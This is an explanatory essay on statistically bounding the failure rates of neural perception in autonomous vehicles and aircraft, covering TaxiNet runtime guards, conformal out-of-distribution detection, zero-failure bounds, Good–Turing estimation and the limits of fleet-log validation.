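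These changes improve detection but remove guarantees that the proof needs. With a threshold above zero on the number of violations, the monitor accepts inputs that cause some violations. The method also rescales most of the monitored values, so that only their proportions matter. In the two-neuron example, (2, 3) and (20, 30) have the same proportions but give outputs of 2 and 11. A monitor that checked only proportions would accept both, and the output would have no upper limit.

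### TaxiNet: a guard inside a model of the whole aircraft

Even with a proven limit on a network's output, the developer doesn't know how often the vehicle will fail. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre-line and its heading relative to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centre. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

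The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities:

1. The researchers divide the distance into five bands and the heading into three.
2. They run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, and count how often it reports each band when the aircraft is really in a given band.
3. They convert the counts into probabilities and combine them with simple models of the controller and of the aircraft's movement.
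4. PRISM, a program that analyses systems with random behaviour, calculates the probability of a failure within a given number of moves.

The counts for the heading were:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points right, the network outputs "left" for 211 of 1,972 images, or 10.7%. The model uses this share as the probability of that error. The error is dangerous because a controller correcting for a supposed left turn will steer the aircraft further right.

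The run-time guard checks neuron values against rules that a program extracted from TaxiNet's behaviour. Each rule describes a pattern associated with an error of more than 1 metre or 5°. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another picture. After a set number of failed checks in a row, it hands control to the pilot or another fallback. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%), and the researchers rebuilt the probability tables from the accepted images.

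The published analysis plots the failure probabilities for different numbers of moves. A hand calculation from the model code in the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), gives these approximate values for an aircraft that starts on the centre-line, points straight ahead and makes three moves:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the line | 0.9% | 0.4% |
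| More than 35° off course | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard roughly halves both probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the same short horizon, to allow for the limited number of images, and the intervals were narrower with the guard. They could not complete these calculations for more moves within two hours of computing time. They say a short horizon is enough for this system because it only steers between neighbouring waypoints.

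The intervals leave out any error that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never reported that the aircraft pointed right when it pointed left. Even with no such errors in 2,101 independent images, the true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

The model also treats successive pictures as independent. Under that assumption, if the system allows three attempts, the chance that all three fail the check is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. But a second picture from the same place will usually show the same glare or skid marks, so if the first picture fails, the second probably will too. The true rate of handovers to the pilot could be much higher, up to 17.9% if the result never changed between attempts. Perception errors can persist from one move to the next for the same reason, which the model also leaves out.

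Unlike a box monitor, which rejects whatever does not resemble normal data, TaxiNet's guard rejects only inputs that resemble known errors, so an unforeseen input that matches none of its rules passes. In a talk on this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu suggests using OOD detectors as guards. To put a box monitor into the same model, a developer could count the images the monitor accepts and rebuild the tables from them.

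### When the images stop being representative

More fundamentally, whichever guard is used, the result from Păsăreanu and colleagues depends on the assumptions that the distribution of images never shifts and that the 11,108 images represent it. They describe the result as an average-case analysis. It therefore gives no failure probability for cases where the distribution does shift, which are the cases where an OOD detector matters most.

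Lighting alone can greatly change how often a network errs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts TaxiNet's errors separately for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre-line and pointing straight ahead, the network was correct in 964 bright images and gave one particular wrong heading in 44. In dark images, it was correct in 499 and gave that same wrong heading in 621.

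The 2025 paper analyses each condition separately and then combines the results. It looks for a limit ε such that, if the chance of failure on the next stretch is at most ε in every condition, the same is true again at the end of that stretch. The chance of failure over n stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, in whatever order the conditions occur. If ε is 1%, the chance of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The result still depends on having representative images for each condition, and it doesn't cover conditions without images.

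Other follow-up work changes what the aircraft does when perception is uncertain. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network for the taxiing task reports a set of possible positions instead of one, and a component called a shield uses these sets to block unsafe actions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) keeps the single estimate but replaces each error probability with an interval that accounts for the sample size. Both methods still get their numbers from labelled images.

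A worst-case analysis avoids this dependence. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves the network out of the analysis and allows its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. Software then computes which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, and a monitor stops the system when the estimates depart from them. This works because the controller acts only on the estimates, so from a known starting position, the sequence of estimates determines the steering commands. The model of the aircraft's movement then shows where those commands lead.

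This guarantee covers darkness, glare and unforeseen objects in the camera image because it makes no assumption about the images. It does depend on the starting position and on the model of how the aircraft moves, so a slippery taxiway could invalidate the guarantee. As Păsăreanu points out, the monitor keeps the aircraft safe but can prevent it from operating. How often that happens depends on the network's accuracy, which the developer can estimate only from images.

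## What data sampled from operation can bound

TaxiNet's failure probabilities hold only if the labelled images represent what the camera will record in service. The surest way to get such images is to collect them during operation. Cheng and colleagues propose doing this for cars in two stages. The manufacturer first sells the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature. Owners drive in all reasonable situations, so the cars also record snow, darkness and other conditions that the later automated mode will exclude. A software update then adds automated driving within a restricted operating domain.

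The record from the first stage becomes the population for a statistical test. Every input the detector accepts has to lie inside the domain, so accepting an image from outside it is a miss. Cheng and colleagues suggest a year of fleet driving with an unchanged configuration. They assume the cameras work correctly, so the test would not cover failed sensors.

With such a record, nobody has to choose the outliers. The impossibility theorems also do not rule out a useful result, because they assume that outliers could come from any distribution, while this test samples the distribution the fleet encounters. The two-page proposal gives no data or sample sizes, but the sample sizes can be calculated with standard statistics.

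### How many outliers a low miss rate requires

Suppose the detector misses a share q of all outliers and the log contains n independent ones. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001 and n is 3,000, this chance is just under 5%. A developer who finds no misses among 3,000 outliers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit after n outliers without a miss is

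1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If cars encounter one outlier per 10,000 km, collecting 3,000 outliers takes 30 million km of driving. That is too far for a few test cars, but 10,000 customers who each drive 15,000 km a year would cover it in about ten weeks.

Even a good detector can easily fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 outliers without a miss. The developer can allow for one miss by testing on about 4,700 outliers, or for two by testing on 6,300, but has to choose the number before seeing the results.

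A detector that passes could still miss one outlier every 10 million km. Not every miss causes a crash, so this may be acceptable. Showing safety directly from crashes takes much more driving. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, according to RAND, a US research organisation. By the same rule, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher.

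BMW's engineers tried to avoid such distances when they developed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how they tested redundant parts separately and combined the results. In its simplified example, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never fails, another fails once and the third fails twice. The estimated failure probability for a sensor with k failures is (k + 1)/1,002, so the sensor with no failures gets 1/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

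The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that defeats two of the sensors at once. The system would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, but the 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Multiplying a network's error rate by its detector's miss rate would be similarly hard to justify if the detector uses the network's own internal values.

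### Conformal calibration limits false alarms

Developers have far more normal images than outliers. Conformal calibration uses the normal ones to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, apply it to driving:

1. The developer trains the detector on some of the normal images and keeps the rest as a calibration set.
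2. The detector computes an outlier score for every calibration image.
3. In operation, the detector scores each new image and calculates its p-value, the share of calibration images with a score at least as high.
4. If the p-value is below a chosen limit ε, the detector flags the image.

Suppose there are 999 calibration images and the threshold κ is their tenth-highest score. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 images is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new image is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, as with the box monitors. Its score is above κ only if it ranks in the top ten, so the false-alarm rate is 1%.

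This result does not depend on what the score measures. A detector that gave every image a random number would also raise false alarms on 1% of normal images, and it would miss 99% of outliers. The calibration set contains no outliers, so we cannot use it to estimate how they score. *Principled OOD Detection via Multiple Testing* combines several scores with conformal p-values, but its guarantee also covers only false alarms on normal inputs.

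Exchangeability is also a problem in a moving car, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If one normal frame has an unusually high score, the next 20 probably will too. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this. They also found that alarms based on single p-values would be too frequent, so they combine N p-values into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ a · p_k^(a−1) da

The product runs over the N p-values, and M grows when many of them are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 180 million. One version of the detector computes its p-values from several autoencoder reconstructions of the current image. The other uses the last N frames and measures how far a network's representation of each frame lies from the centre of the representations of normal frames.

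In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A network estimated the distance from camera images and a controller braked. The training images had rain settings of up to 20 on a scale of 100, and anything above 20 counted as an outlier. The rain stayed below this limit in 108 of the 200 test drives and gradually rose above it in the other 92. Across 12 settings, the detector caught all 92 of those drives and raised between zero and two false alarms. The average delay ranged from 0.6 to 1.04 seconds after the rain passed the limit, and a car at 95 km/h travels about 24 metres in 0.9 seconds.

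The zero-failure bound supports a miss rate below 3.2% after 92 drives without a miss, but only for gradually increasing rain in this simulator. The conformal guarantee does not cover these alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same drives.

A second experiment used black lines painted on the road to mislead the network that steered the car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives with such lines, but the car crashed in only 69. Lin, Dutta and colleagues argue from similar cases that a monitor should predict danger directly, because a system can often cope with an unfamiliar input (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, 2025).

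Their monitor predicts how close a vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule, and gives a range for the answer. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which does not need exchangeability. After each prediction, the method compares the range with what happened. It widens later ranges after an error and narrows them slightly after a success:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, δ_t is the setting in use at step t, γ is the step size, and e_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A smaller δ_t gives a wider range. If δ and the starting value of δ_t are both 5% and γ is 0.01, the average error rate over 10,000 predictions must be within one percentage point of the target, however the conditions change.

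This works because the vehicle soon gets feedback on whether each prediction was right. An OOD detector gets no feedback on whether a frame it accepted was an outlier, so it cannot correct its miss rate in this way.

### Two guarantees meant to cover misses

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) try to limit how often a detector misses out-of-distribution data. As in PAC learning, the guarantee has an error limit ε and may be wrong with a small probability δ. Their autoencoder compresses each image to 16 numbers and learns how these are distributed for normal images. It was trained on 1,600 CARLA images of one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions. The detector accepts an image if enough of 200 calibration images have similar numbers.

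Prashant and Easwaran want an upper bound on the probability that an accepted input is an outlier. They consider it infeasible to learn and sample from the distribution of outliers, so they sample from the autoencoder's distribution and count how many samples the detector rejects. If it rejects none of N samples, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N), the same as the zero-failure bound. In the largest experiment, the detector rejected 43,235 of a million samples, and the bound was 4.33% with δ set to one in a million.

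But this figure is an upper bound on how often the detector rejects samples from its own model of normal images, which is closer to a false-alarm rate than a miss rate. A detector that accepted everything would reject none of the million samples and get a bound of 0.0014%, although it would miss every outlier. The published results do not include the number of rainy or dark images the detector accepted.

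A later method applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) look for unusual transitions between states, such as those caused by a change in gravity. They train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state, record the errors in the training environment, and promise to detect a fraction 1 − δ of outliers.

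For a δ of 5%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the recorded normal errors. The detector raises an alarm when none of the five autoencoders has an error below the threshold. With a single autoencoder, the guarantee would hold if outliers produced errors at least as large as normal transitions do, but the detector would also raise an alarm on 95% of normal transitions.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the high false-alarm rate and use five autoencoders to reduce it. If the five errors are independent, the rate falls to 77%. But an outlier then has five chances to be missed, so one whose errors are no larger than normal ones is missed 23% of the time instead of 5%. Outliers can have such errors, as Bouman and Heskes' experiments with autoencoders showed.

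In four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart, the method's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, the highest of the methods compared. Half of the 2,000 test runs in each task used the unchanged training environment, and the other half had altered physics or disturbed actions. AUROC combines all thresholds, so these results do not show whether the promised detection rate held at any particular δ.

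### Estimating the share of events nobody has seen

The zero-failure bound covers unforeseen outliers in proportion to how often they occur, provided they appear in the sample at their natural rate. Developers can also use Good–Turing estimation to estimate how much of future driving will involve object types outside a known set. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

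The method estimates the probability that the next event will be of a new type as f₁/n, where n is the number of logged events and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. If 2,000 unusual events include 60 types seen once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. The reason is that exactly 60 of the 2,000 events have a type that appears nowhere else in the log, so each of those 60 would have been new if it had come last.

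If an unusual event occurs once every 10,000 km and has a 3% chance of being a new type, a new type appears about every 330,000 km. A fleet that drives 150 million km a year would at first encounter more than one new type a day.

The estimate is uncertain even with 2,000 events. A standard 95% upper limit, valid for any mix of types, is

f₁/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln 40 / n)

In this example the limit is between 13% and 14%. Reducing the second term to one percentage point would take about 215,000 events.

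This limit applies to one check at a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks it every week and stops once it looks low enough has more than a 5% chance of stopping too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on records of AI coding agents, where it was tighter than the usual Good–Turing limits, and suggest it may be useful in other fields.

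A low chance of new types is no evidence that the detector catches the known ones. If it misses 0.1% of outliers of known types and all outliers of new types, and 3% of future outliers are of new types, its overall miss rate is about 3.1%. Adding more photographs of known types cannot reduce that rate much.

Researchers have used related estimates in road-safety validation, but mostly for ordinary traffic. The StreetWise project collects the traffic scenarios that an automated vehicle may meet. In a thesis on the project, Celin used statistical methods from biology to estimate how many classes of scenario exist and how complete the project's database was. The number of missing classes is less useful for safety than their combined probability, because a thousand missing classes may matter little if each is extremely rare.

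*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to conditions that appear in the data but too rarely to support reliable predictions. It notes that researchers have seldom linked such estimates to the risks of deploying machine learning. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020), of the car supplier Bosch, want the decision to release a vehicle to include an argument that few enough unknowns remain, followed by monitoring on the road. They assume a 10% probability for unknown objects in their worked example, and a Good–Turing estimate from a fleet log could replace such an assumption.

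Software testers already use this method. *STADS* (2018) treats program behaviours as species and uses the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper bound on the chance that an undiscovered error remains after automated tests have found none. *ADS residual risk* (2021), a blog post by Foretellix, a company that tests automated vehicles, gives three reasons why this is not enough for driving: generated tests do not occur at the rate of real events, engineers change the tests between runs, and the estimate ignores severity. A fleet log solves the first problem, but the estimate still ignores severity because a plastic bag and a fallen mattress each count as one type.

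### When the log gives a false picture

**Independence.** *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that exceptional events across a fleet are generally neither random nor independent. One snowstorm can affect hundreds of cars running the same software. Suppose 3,000 outliers come from 30 storms, and the detector either catches or misses every image from a given storm. The log then contains only 30 independent tests, and the limit on the miss rate is 9.5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent tests would give.

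Duplicates can distort the Good–Turing estimate even more. If two cars had recorded each of the 60 rare objects, no type would appear only once, and the estimated chance of a new type would be zero. The developer therefore has to group records by place and time and count each group once.

**Stable conditions.** A test on last year's driving supports a claim about next year's only if the mix of outliers stays similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that developers can only estimate this mix from limited data, which may be biased or out of date. Suppose the detector always misses a new kind of delivery robot that accounts for one outlier in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 outliers has a 74% chance of containing none of these robots. If they become popular and account for one outlier in 100, the detector will miss at least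 1% of all outliers, ten times the 0.1% limit the developer claimed.

The fleet proposal takes its test data from cars that people drive, but the result has to apply to cars that drive themselves. An automated car may choose different routes, speeds and distances, which would change what its camera records. If the manufacturer replaces the camera, the old images may no longer be representative. If it changes only the detector, it can run the new version on the stored images, but this isn't a fresh test if engineers used those images to improve the detector.

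The zero-failure bound is valid only if reviewers can find any outliers that the detector accepted. If the cars save only the images that the detector flags, the log will contain no misses, however many occurred. At an average of 50 km/h, 30 million km is 600,000 hours of video. Watching it all at ten times normal speed would take about 35 person-years, and reviewers would probably overlook small objects.

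Weather records and satellite positioning can identify drives in snow or outside the permitted area without a reviewer or the detector. Unexpected objects are harder to find. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to narrow the search in lidar data. Engineers model the conditions known to affect the sensor, and a statistical test picks out a subset of real scenes for experts to examine. The experts suggest what else may have affected the sensor, and the engineers add it to the model and test again. This can reveal conditions that nobody had listed, but the experts do not examine the scenes that the test leaves out.

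Li and colleagues also show how an imperfect automatic labeller can replace some of the human checks without invalidating the limit. A second detector could serve as the labeller for a fleet log, provided people still checked enough images to account for the detector's errors.

If reviewers recognise only a share r of the detector's misses and find none among n outliers, the data support a miss rate below about 3/(r·n). With 3,000 outliers and reviewers who recognise one miss in ten, the limit is 1%, compared with 0.1% if they recognised every miss. The developer can estimate r by staging outliers and checking how many the reviewers find, but can only stage kinds of object that someone has already thought of.
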